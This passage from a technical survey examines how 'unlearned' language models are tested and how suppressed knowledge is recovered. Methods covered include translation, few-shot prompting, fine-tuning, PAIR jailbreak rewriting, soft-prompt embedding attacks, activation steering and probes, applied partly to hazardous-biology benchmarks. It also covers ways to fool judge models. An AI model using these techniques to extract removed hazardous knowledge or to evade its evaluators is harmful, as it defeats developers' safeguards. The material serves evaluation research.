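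*REBEL* used a stricter judge, which rejected ambiguous replies even when they scored about 0.8. The two studies' results for RMU differ sharply. In *REBEL*, it was the second most resistant of seven methods on TOFU, at 16.5%, while Gupta and colleagues found it the leakiest of four, at 84.3%. The difference in judges probably contributed to this gap, since the wrong genre that scored 0.213 came from the RMU model. It may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also differ in model size, number of forgotten authors and prompts.

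A strict judge can also score replies incorrectly. In one *REBEL* test, the judge gave only 0.20 to a reply that correctly named Karachi as the city where an author grew up. In another, the model invented a title for an author's next book, and the judge counted this as a leak, although the correct answer was that nobody had published any information about the book.

Automated search makes false successes more likely because every extra reply is another chance for the judge to accept a wrong answer. If a judge wrongly accepted one reply in 10,000, independently each time, then 4,220 replies per question would produce at least one false success on about 34% of questions. At one error in 1,000, the share would be over 98%. The search also uses the judge's scores to guide the next round, so it can drift towards replies that score well without containing the answer.

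*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that attacks on refusal training that sample very many replies owed much of their reported success to an automatic judge flagging harmless replies as harmful. The finding came from human labels on 6,642 replies that the judge had flagged. Four other widely used judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance at separating harmful replies from harmless ones. Judges may do better on unlearning, because checking a reply against a known fact is probably easier than deciding whether it is harmful, but evaluators should measure their accuracy.

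A language-model judge may also misgrade the output of a damaged model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted as correct up to 35% of replies consisting only of punctuation. Unlearned models do produce such replies, as the line breaks from GradDiff show. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that putting a single refusal sentence before a harmful reply changed the verdicts of language-model judges 39% to 88% of the time. An unlearned model that apologises and then gives the forgotten answer might therefore pass an unlearning test.

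*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends having people label a sample of the replies and reporting the judge's precision (the share of its positive verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of real successes it catches). *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported success rate by the precision, so a rate of 60% with a precision of 0.8 becomes 48%. The sample has to come from the attack itself, because a judge that does well on ordinary replies may do badly on the unusual ones a search selects. Requiring several successful replies per question before counting a leak also helps. A reference model's score under the same search would include both the judge's mistakes and lucky guesses.

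## Few-shot examples and background text in the prompt

An evaluator can also put text before the question, such as a few answered examples or a paragraph about the subject. Language models can learn a task or a fact from the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The added text may therefore either help an unlearned model use knowledge it still has or supply knowledge it has lost.

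### Four grades of cue

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Ilse Varnholt, an invented painter, named her tortoise Admiral. An evaluator asks for the tortoise's name and gets a wrong answer. The table lists four kinds of text the evaluator could add to the prompt before asking again, from least to most revealing.

| Cue | Example | What the answer "Admiral" would show |
|---|---|---|
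| Format examples | Answered questions about the capitals of Peru and Kenya | The model retained the name |
| Same-subject examples | Answered questions about other painters and their pets | The model probably retained the name, unless the examples reveal a pattern |
| Background text | "Ilse Varnholt gave all her pets naval ranks." | Retention, but only if a reference model guesses the name less often from the same text |
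| Answer text | "Varnholt's tortoise, Admiral, slept in her studio." | The model can use text in front of it |

Background text is the hardest to judge because, even if it doesn't contain the name, a model that had never heard of Varnholt might guess "Admiral" from the naval ranks, perhaps one time in five.

### Answered questions on unrelated subjects

An unlearned model may respond to a forget-set question with a refusal or nonsense. Putting a few answered questions before the question in the prompt makes a direct answer the most likely continuation, which can bring out knowledge that remains in the model. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, or five-shot prompting if there are five examples.

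Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested this kind of prompting on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct after unlearning with RMU and LLMU. Their version of LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. One unlearning task used WMDP's texts on hazardous biology and computer security. The other used Wikipedia articles to remove biology as a whole, and they tested this with MMLU's biology-related subjects.

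Their five examples came from one of 17 unrelated MMLU subjects, such as marketing or jurisprudence. They also reworded the questions as poems or conversations, replaced technical terms with plain words, added filler text and translated the questions into eleven languages. For each model they reported the highest accuracy from any test. Five-shot prompting and translation were each the most successful in five of the twelve combinations of model, method and question set.

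In their abstract, Doshi and Stickland report an increase in accuracy of up to 1,750%. This figure comes from the Llama model unlearned with LLMU, which scored 1.0% on WMDP's computer-security questions in English and 17.8% in Farsi. That is a gain of 16.8 percentage points, but the new score is still below the 25% expected from guessing. If the model had started at 10%, the same final score would have been an increase of 78%. The largest increase they report for five-shot prompting is 250%, from 7.4% to 25.9%.

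The starting points were low partly because of how Doshi and Stickland chose their models. They tuned each method until it produced a model that scored below 20% on the forgotten subject and above 50% on MMLU. Random guessing would score above 20%, so this rule favoured models that left many questions unanswered. The RMU version of Zephyr scored only 14.6% on WMDP biology here, compared with 31.2% when Li and colleagues scored it by letter.

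Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions a model answered. Dividing the overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions it answered. The table shows both for five of the twelve combinations, before and after the most successful test.

| Model and questions | Most successful test | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
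| Llama, LLMU, WMDP computer security | Farsi translation | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 51.4% → 46.8% |
| Llama, LLMU, WMDP biology | Hindi translation | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% |
| Llama, LLMU, MMLU biology subjects | Five chemistry examples | 11.7% → 39.6% | 20% → 62% | 57.2% → 64.3% |
| Llama, RMU, MMLU biology subjects | Five jurisprudence examples | 13.6% → 37.6% | 40% → 89% | 34.2% → 42.4% |
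| Llama, RMU, WMDP biology | Five mathematics examples | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% |

The Farsi translation worked by getting the model to answer at all. On the roughly 750 questions it answered, its accuracy was 46.8%, close to the original model's 46.6% on the full set. It may have answered the easier questions, but this accuracy is far above chance and is much better evidence of retained knowledge than the 1,750% figure.

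The chemistry examples also revealed retained knowledge. With them, the LLMU model answered three times as many biology questions and got 64.3% of those right, while the original model answered all the questions and got 69.6% right. On WMDP biology, by contrast, the mathematics examples doubled the RMU model's accuracy by making it answer more questions. The share of answered questions it got right did not rise, so the gain revealed little, if any, hidden knowledge.

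The RMU model still had the knowledge, however. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the unlearned models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The RMU version of Llama then scored 72.0% on WMDP biology, slightly above the original model's 71.0%. The other unlearned models also recovered almost completely, in most cases within 100 steps. Doshi and Stickland conclude that both methods teach the model a filter that withholds answers.

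*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the words in a question that contribute most to a correct answer and prompts the model to focus on them. It gives examples in which this alone brought back an "unlearned" answer. The prompt stresses words already in the question and adds no new facts, though an attacker may lack the knowledge needed to choose the right words.

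### Answered questions on the same subject

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested whether examples closer to the forgotten material work better. They placed answered questions from three sources before WMDP's biology questions: school and college biology in MMLU, safe expert-level questions that GPT-5.2 wrote on neighbouring topics, and WMDP itself. The five unlearning methods they tested included ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a model to avoid words it associates with expertise in the subject.

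| Examples before the question | Original Zephyr | Zephyr, ELM | Llama-3-8B, ELM | Zephyr, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 26.6% | 33.2% | 31.7% |
| School and college biology | 63.6% | 55.8% | 39.1% | 28.6% |
| Safe expert-level questions | 64.2% | 47.1% | 34.3% | 24.4% |
| Other WMDP biology questions | 65.0% | 39.7% | 29.6% | 24.9% |

With school and college biology examples, the ELM version of Zephyr regained about three-quarters of its lost accuracy. Examples closer to the forget set recovered less. A likely reason is that text resembling the forget set triggers the suppression that unlearning trained into the model, as it did when Pan and Wang's RMU model lost its general abilities after a conversation about WMDP biology. If the examples had instead been teaching the model hazardous biology, the WMDP questions should have helped most.

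Few-shot examples didn't help models unlearned with the other four methods, and their scores with examples were between 24% and 29%. Several scored exactly 24.67%, which suggests they chose the same letter every time, as some of Pan and Wang's models apparently did. A gradient-based prompt search raised the score to 60.1% for the Llama model unlearned with SimNPO and to 62.5% for one unlearned with OrthoGrad, a method that adjusts its updates to avoid interfering with retained data. Both had scored about 25% with few-shot examples.

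Same-subject examples from the same benchmark can also raise a model's score even if it has retained no knowledge of the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model could pick up this pattern from answered examples. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

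They also trained models from scratch on data from which they had filtered biology text related to biological threats, so these models come close to true reference models. They compared the filtered models with ones that had seen the text and then undergone circuit breaking, a method that redirects activations on harmful text. With 16 answered examples in the prompt, the filtered models were more accurate than the circuit-broken ones. A model never trained on the material can thus outscore one whose knowledge of it is suppressed, so a modest gain from same-subject examples is not in itself evidence of retained knowledge.

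### Background text without the answer

When Lynch and colleagues added opening lines or summaries of the Harry Potter books to the prompt, leaving out the facts they were testing, the unlearned model's Familiarity score rose modestly. Test designers need a rule for what such text may include. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds descriptions of a forgotten person but requires that they not identify the person unambiguously. For the football manager Alex Ferguson, the description is of a veteran coach known for leading competitive teams. That fits many people, which makes a lucky guess less likely, but a model with no memory of Ferguson in particular could still guess correctly because it would now guess a coach rather than a singer.

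If another language model writes the text, it can include clues to the answer that go unnoticed. Diamant and colleagues tried PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another's restrictions. Some of PAIR's introductions stated the answer outright, and the researchers caught these by checking whether the reply merely repeated the prompt. Others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning the general kind of change that the question then asked about. The researchers left PAIR out of their benchmark because they couldn't rule out such hints.

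### Text that contains the answer

Text that contains the answer can't show whether the weights still hold it, but it raises a separate problem for developers. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removing knowledge can't stop a model from using it once someone puts it in the prompt. They call this ununlearning and define it as using in-context learning to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the removed material, then with a suitable prompt

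M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

so the unlearned model behaves much like the original one.

Their example is a model that stores concepts as combinations of simpler ones. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who removes the concept of a tiger must leave "big", "striped" and "cat" in place, because the model needs them to describe zebras and house cats. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again because it still has the simpler concepts.

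Retraining from scratch without the forget set would not help, because the retrained model could use a definition given in the prompt just as well. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to prevent a model from producing certain content must also filter its inputs and outputs for as long as the model is in use. They limit the argument to this purpose, excluding unlearning for privacy. They acknowledge that filters are imperfect, partly because the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

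### Evidence for and against the argument

Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest version of their claim. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in WMDP's forget set, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models had never trained on this material but performed well when the abstract was in the prompt, so filtering the training data had removed the knowledge without removing the ability to use it.

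This tests reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The results therefore don't show that a model can rebuild a removed concept from harmless parts, as in the tiger example. That ability would be more worrying, because it would also help users who don't have the missing text. Someone who already has the right paper gains less from the model, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use the same tool without the model.

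The circuit-broken models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted answering even with the relevant abstract in the prompt, so Shumailov and colleagues go too far when they claim that no unlearning method could do better than a model that never saw the knowledge. Models that combined circuit breaking with filtered training data resisted too. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract, so the protection holds only while the developer controls the weights.

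Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found the same inability after ordinary unlearning and treat it as damage. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B unlearn 5% of the TOFU authors, then put each correct answer in the prompt with its question. A language-model judge scored the replies from 0 to 1. After unlearning with RMU, Gemma scored 0.00 and Qwen 0.05, and the replies were often strings of repeated syllables. After unlearning with NPO, Gemma scored 0.81 and Qwen 0.84.

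A model that had never been trained on the authors could have copied the answer from the prompt, so failing to do so is a sign that unlearning has impaired the model on the topic. This impairment also causes practical problems. A user who pastes in their own medical record and asks for a summary could get gibberish because the developer removed that record from the weights.

Peng and colleagues add a term to the training objective that penalises the unlearned model for answering differently from the original when the forgotten text is in the prompt. With this term, RMU's scores rose to 0.99 and 0.97 when the prompt contained the answer, but only from 0.00 to 0.01 when it did not. The models could therefore use the supplied text without recalling the facts on their own. An evaluator who saw only the scores with the answer supplied would wrongly conclude that unlearning had failed.

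Whether a developer should add this term depends on what they are trying to remove. It makes sense for copyrighted or personal text that users may legitimately supply. For hazardous knowledge, a model's inability to use supplied text adds protection, though fine-tuning easily removes it, as circuit breaking shows. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for models that can use supplied text. A provider that keeps its weights private could serve a model without the hazardous knowledge and let only trusted users connect it to a database that contains that knowledge.

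### Models that look up the answer

If a model can search, it can find the background text without the user's help. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearned models with tools such as web search and document retrieval. After Qwen-3-4B was trained with NPO to forget well-known people from RWKU, its average ROUGE-L recall on the forget set fell from 57.7 to 44.6. With tools, it rose to 68.6, which is higher than the original model's score without tools but lower than the original's 74.6 with them. On MUSE's Harry Potter questions, unlearning lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8.

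The rise shows that unlearning alone does little to keep the answers from users. It is not evidence that the weights retained the facts, since a search engine can supply them. Unlearning also generally made the models call their tools more often on forget-set questions, perhaps because they could no longer answer from memory.

Chen and colleagues then trained the models further in simulated tool environments, with a reward that penalised searching for forgotten facts or giving them in the reply, and encouraged normal tool use on other questions. The NPO model's score with tools fell from 68.6 to 47.5 on RWKU and from 29.8 to 15.8 on MUSE. Both are still above its scores without tools, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding controls on the tools and monitoring while the model runs. In the case they study, where other companies build agents on an open-weight model, the original developer can't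 enforce either measure.

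## Reading knowledge from intermediate activations

The tests described so far judge an unlearned model by its replies or its next-token probabilities. An evaluator who has the weights can also examine the activations that produce those outputs. If the activations still contain the answer, unlearning has stopped the model from giving the answer but has not removed the knowledge.

### Where an answer forms

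Current language models pass text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary and so produces one logit for each. The model has to compute the answer before this last step turns it into a word.

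To find out where this happens, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and a reference model on all but 5% of its fictitious authors. For each token of a forgotten answer, they replaced the reference model's hidden state at one layer with the fully trained model's and let the reference model finish the computation. On its own, the reference model predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, because many words are predictable from the preceding ones. With the transplanted state, it predicted all of them. Transplants often worked from a middle layer onwards, and this layer varied widely from token to token. These results are more informative than success at the last layer, where a transplant would work almost automatically because so little computation remains.

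Once a model has formed an answer, its remaining layers mostly turn that answer into a word, so an unlearning method can make the answer less probable by changing only those layers. Xiang and colleagues saw roughly this in their multilingual tests. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that unlearning in the deep layers left facts accessible in other languages, while unlearning in shallow layers brought accuracy close to zero in every language. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restored parts of unlearned models to their original state to see which ones brought the knowledge back. It found that unlearning had changed how strongly the final layers used stored facts, but not the stored facts themselves.

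### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's last step early. If h is the hidden state at layer ℓ, φ the final rescaling and W the unembedding matrix, then

logits at layer ℓ = W φ(h)

The evaluator runs the question through the model, records the hidden state at the last position in each layer, and lists the tokens with the highest logits for each layer. An answer that ranks high at layer 20 and disappears by layer 28 was probably suppressed in the later layers.

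The lens requires no training, so it can't learn the answers from the evaluator. But it works only if the middle layers represent words the same way as the last layer. Otherwise it returns noise even when the answer is there. Failing to find an answer is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, as the lens's poor result on the RMU version of Zephyr showed.

### Extracting facts deleted by model editing

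Patil and colleagues used the lens to test model editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights to alter a single fact. They compared the editing methods ROME, which changes one layer, and MEMIT, which spreads the change over several. Their main experiments deleted one fact at a time from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They used only facts that GPT-J knew and that had single-token answers, 587 from the CounterFact collection and 454 from zsRE, a set of Wikipedia-based questions.

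They tried three attacks, each with a budget of 20 candidate answers:

- Head projection takes the four most likely tokens from each of five middle layers.
- Probability delta takes the two tokens whose probability rises most between neighbouring layers, at ten layers. It exploits the tendency of a deleted answer to surface in the middle of the model and then vanish.
- Rephrasing needs only text access. It draws five replies to each of four paraphrases of the question.

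The table gives success rates after ROME edits on CounterFact. Each row is a different training objective for the edit, and the last column shows how much accuracy the model lost on neighbouring facts.

| What the edit trains the model to do | Head projection | Probability delta | Rephrasing | Neighbouring accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with the word "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 points |
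| Give the answer a low probability | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 points |
| Give a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 points |
| Keep the answer out of the lens's top tokens | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 6.4 points |
| Spread the lens's probabilities evenly | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 points |
| Delete the answer for paraphrases as well | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% | 6.2 points |

The first row is the source of the 38% and 29% that Patil and colleagues report in their introduction. With one candidate instead of 20, the probability delta attack still succeeded 18% of the time. Attacks recovered more facts in other settings. For example, head projection recovered 89% of the facts when MEMIT edited the model to say "dummy" on zsRE.

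The best defence made the lens's probabilities as even as possible at the attacked layers and those after them, which cut the attack's success rate from 38% to 2.4%. Patil and colleagues report no further damage to the model's knowledge, which is true compared with lowering the answer's probability, but the defence harmed neighbouring facts more than the "dummy" edit did. Rephrasing the prompt still worked 28% of the time, so at least some of the deleted facts were still in the weights and only hidden from the lens.

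The defence was also much less effective in other settings. With MEMIT, the two lens attacks still succeeded 34% and 39% of the time on CounterFact. On GPT2-XL, a smaller model edited with ROME, the probability delta attack succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 34% after the "dummy" edit.

The defence against rephrasing added model-written paraphrases to the edit's training data. It worked when the attacker used those paraphrases, but the attack's success rate returned to 29% with new ones. A more aggressive edit reduced the success rate, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 27.8 points.

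Patil and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned the facts, so the share of their successes due to guessing is unknown. Some questions ask for a person's nationality or mother tongue, which the name often suggests, and such a model might well have the right answer among 20 candidates. The 2.4% may therefore be lower than it would score.

### Trained probes

The logit lens reads the hidden state only along the directions that the model uses to choose words. Information can also lie along other directions, even in a model that has not undergone unlearning. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model, after 512 steps of its original training. A classifier trained on the hidden states could identify almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's own output was still at chance.

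A supervised linear probe is a classifier of this kind. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's behaviour, applies such probes to answers in five steps:

1. For each question, it pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, which it takes from the model's own replies if possible.
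2. It feeds the question and each answer to the model and records the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
3. It trains one probe per layer to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.
4. It selects the layer whose probe does best on a separate development set.
5. It reports the selected probe's average score for the correct answers in a test set.

A probe that found no useful information would average about 0.5, because half of its training examples are correct. But if the incorrect examples are the model's own mistakes, a probe could score well above 0.5 even when the model knows nothing about the subject. The mistakes are text the model was likely to write, while the correct answers may be text it would never have written, so the probe could learn to separate likely text from unlikely text.

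Unsupervised probes do without labelled answers. The best-known method comes from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The evaluator writes every question as a contrast pair, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records both hidden states. Subtracting the average state of each group removes the trivial difference between the two words. The probe then learns to minimise

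(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ and p₋ are its outputs for the "yes" and "no" versions. The first term makes the outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second rules out the lazy solution of answering 0.5 to everything.

The probe is trained without correct answers, so it can't learn the forgotten facts from labels. Training also doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so the evaluator has to decide that afterwards. If the evaluator picks whichever direction scores better, accuracy can't fall below 50%, and an uninformative probe will usually score slightly above it. The probe may also track some other property that reverses between the two versions of a statement, such as whether it sounds positive.

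### Leakage through the hidden states

A yes-or-no probe can show that a model recognises an answer, but not that its activations contain enough information to generate it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained probes that generate text.

They first set out why a clean output proves little. A model turns logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, which ignores any constant added to all the logits. Suppose that moving the hidden state along some direction v changes every logit by the same amount, to within ε. The output then barely responds to anything stored along v. If S is the sensitive answer, R the hidden state, C the preceding text and Z the next token, their theorem bounds the mutual information by

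I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

Here μ is the average position along v for a given answer, N(μ) measures how widely those positions spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise. Only ε depends on the unembedding matrix, so changing that matrix can reduce the leakage in the output to zero without changing the hidden state.

The theorem assumes that the answer affects the hidden state only along v and that the noise there has a bell-shaped distribution. The first bound is zero if the set of possible answers is finite, because N(μ) is zero for a discrete quantity. The theorem shows that this kind of suppression is possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether a method such as NPO produces it.

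To measure leakage, Reisizadeh and colleagues gave each layer its own copy of the model's unembedding matrix, which amounts to a logit lens that can learn. They trained each copy to produce the answers to 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%. They did this on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Measure of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 authors | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Whether the reply implies the correct answer |
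| MUSE, news articles | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Word overlap with the article or answer |
| WMDP biology, as open questions | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | A judge's grade from 1 to 4 |

With almost all the unlearning methods, models leaked more knowledge from their hidden states than in their replies. On WMDP, models trained with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO leaked almost nothing in their replies, but the probes recovered a substantial amount from their hidden states. RMU had looked robust under linear probes but was substantially more vulnerable to generative ones.

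One question in MUSE asks what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The NPO model answered 2004, while a probe at layer 28 gave 2005. The probe's answer may not reflect a suppressed fact, because a model that had never read the article could work out the year from John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005.

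Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report probes on a reference model, and their probes were large enough to learn a lot in training. For the Llama model used on TOFU, the probe's matrix has about 260 million weights and was trained on only 320 questions and answers. TOFU has 20 questions about each author. If they split the questions at random, the probe would have trained on about 16 per author and could have learned an author's genre or country, which would help with the other four. The results are good evidence that the hidden states contain something useful, but it is unclear how much of it is forgotten knowledge.

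### Training a model against its probes

Their proposed remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), adds the probes to the unlearning objective:

forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average probe loss

The probe loss is low when the best available probes can reconstruct the forget-set text from the hidden states. Subtracting it from the training loss trains the model to make even those probes fail. PARS uses NPO's forget loss and probes four layers. It added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two. The table shows its results on TOFU as the percentage of replies that implied the correct answer. For the relearning test, Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set.

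| Model | Forget set | At least one of 64 replies | Forget set after relearning | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 30.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 34.7 |

PARS has the lowest forget-set score, but it leaks only slightly less than NPO over 64 replies and does no better after relearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* claims much more in its introduction, including perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage, but the table shows a reduction of 13% from the original model. The introduction also says that on MUSE, after relearning, PARS reduced verbatim recall by 61% and knowledge of the articles by 19% compared with SAM. The scores behind these claims fell from 41.3 to 26.8 for recall and from 50.1 to 45.3 for knowledge, reductions of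 35% and 10%.

PARS also scored −104.6 on a test of whether the forget-set text was in the training data, while the other models scored between −1.8 and −6.3. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but without a reference model's score, such an extreme value could equally mean that PARS pushed the score too low and left a detectable sign of unlearning.

### Altering activations instead of reading them

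Altering a model's activations, unlike reading them, changes its computation and lets it produce the answer as output. An answer produced this way is better evidence that the model can still use the knowledge than one read from its activations, but an alteration optimised on the answer could also supply that answer.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, altered the input at the level of embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts tokens. Someone typing a prompt can use only the embeddings of real tokens, but someone with the weights can use any numbers. Schwinn and colleagues added one or more arbitrary embeddings after a question and adjusted them with gradient steps to make a compliant opening more likely. The target openings did not contain the answers. Zou and colleagues' version of GCG has the same aim, but searching over embeddings is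 far faster because they can change gradually.

They tested this on Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model with 55 questions. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of them and the unlearned model 3.6%. Under the best attack, the unlearned model answered 30.9%. That attack optimised a single embedding for all the questions and also decoded replies from the middle layers, as the logit lens does. Without decoding from the middle layers, it reached 25.5%.

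These figures overstate what the embedding contributed. The attack counted as successful if any of many replies contained the answer, while the original model had one try. Asking the unlearned model each question 100 times without the attack recovered 27.8% of the answers. The attack was probably not supplying the answers, though, because an embedding optimised on a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest. On TOFU, the attack raised word overlap with the correct answers from below 0.3 to about 0.5 for two unlearning methods, again without a reference model.

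Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, altered the hidden states directly. They wrote versions of each question with the telling names replaced by others, so that a question about Harry Potter became one about an unknown person. They then subtracted the average hidden state of these versions from that of the real question:

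steering vector = A(Q) − (1/N) × Σₙ A(Q*ₙ)

Here A gives the hidden state at the chosen layer, Q is the original question and Q*ₙ is one of its N altered versions. The difference should point towards the forgotten subject. The method added twice this vector just before the final layer, only while the model chose the first token of its reply.

They measured how well an attacker could pick out the correct answer. They drew 2,000 replies per question, scored each by how often its most common word appeared across all the replies, and calculated how well this score separated correct replies from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On 62 Harry Potter questions, the value was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering.

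Steering failed on narrower facts. It made correct answers rarer or left their frequency unchanged on almost all of 40 TOFU questions. On facts that ROME had replaced with false ones in GPT2-XL, steering weakened the false answer without restoring the true one. Correct answers appeared among the most likely tokens in two examples, but Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute this to hints in the names. They suggest that steering works for Harry Potter because the model has many connections between characters, places and events, whereas it learned a TOFU author's birthplace from a single sentence.

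The failure on ROME is not evidence that the facts were gone. Patil and colleagues also used ROME to put false CounterFact answers into GPT2-XL. They recovered the true answer more than 99% of the time with 20 candidates from the middle layers.

### Controls for probes

*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it. A probe can also succeed on an unlearned model because of what the probe learned in training or what the question contained.

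A probe may find the correct answer to a multiple-choice question even if the model lacks the knowledge being tested. By the time the probe reads the hidden state, the model has processed all four options, so the probe needs only a sign of which one fits best. That sign could come from general biology knowledge or from the length of the options, which O'Brien and colleagues found to be a strong hint on WMDP. Open questions avoid this problem because the answer isn't in the input.

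Testing the probe on held-out questions guards against memorised answers if those questions differ from the training questions in subject as well as wording. For TOFU, this means keeping whole authors out of the probe's training data. The evaluator should also choose the layer on a separate set of questions. With 40 yes-or-no test questions and uninformative probes at 32 layers, the best layer's accuracy would average about 66% if the layers' errors were independent. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors, so the actual inflation is smaller but still large enough to mislead.

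Training a probe on random labels measures how much it can learn by itself, a control introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). An evaluator could assign each TOFU author an arbitrary label, train a probe to predict it from some of the questions about that author, and test the probe on the rest. The model can't have encoded these labels, so a high score means that the probe can learn new facts about authors during its own training, and it could have learned the real facts the same way. Labeling individual questions at random would be useless here, because the training labels wouldn't help the probe predict the test labels.

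The reference model is the most direct control, because the evaluator can run the same probe on its activations. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) turns this comparison into a score that needs no trained probe. The method inserts hidden states from another model into the original model, one layer at a time, and measures how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. The fall is Δ₁ for states from the reference model, which lack the knowledge, and Δ₂ for states from the unlearned model. The score averages Δ₂/Δ₁, limited to between 0 and 1, over the layers where Δ₁ is above a small threshold, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ₁. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model's states are no more useful than the reference model's.

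On TOFU, Lee and colleagues' score was 0.50 for a Llama model that had never seen half of the forget set and 1 for one that had seen none of it. To compare measures, they tested how well each one separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 that were not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their score reached 0.971, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens, also measured against a reference model, and 0.722 for the word overlap of the models' replies.

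The score is capped at 1, so it can't show overshooting. A method that scrambles hidden states reversibly might appear to have erased the knowledge, because the original model couldn't decode the scrambled states. Computing the score also requires a reference model. For TOFU, producing one takes one short round of fine-tuning, but for hazardous biology it would mean training a model from scratch on filtered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

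## Robustness claims for RMU on the WMDP benchmark and how they failed

Many of the tests described so far include RMU. Linear probes and the logit lens found almost nothing in the activations of an RMU model, yet altering those activations restored all the accuracy the model had lost. Both results follow from what RMU trains a model to do, although they seem to contradict each other.

### The two losses

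Li and colleagues compute both of RMU's losses on the activations at one chosen layer:

forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

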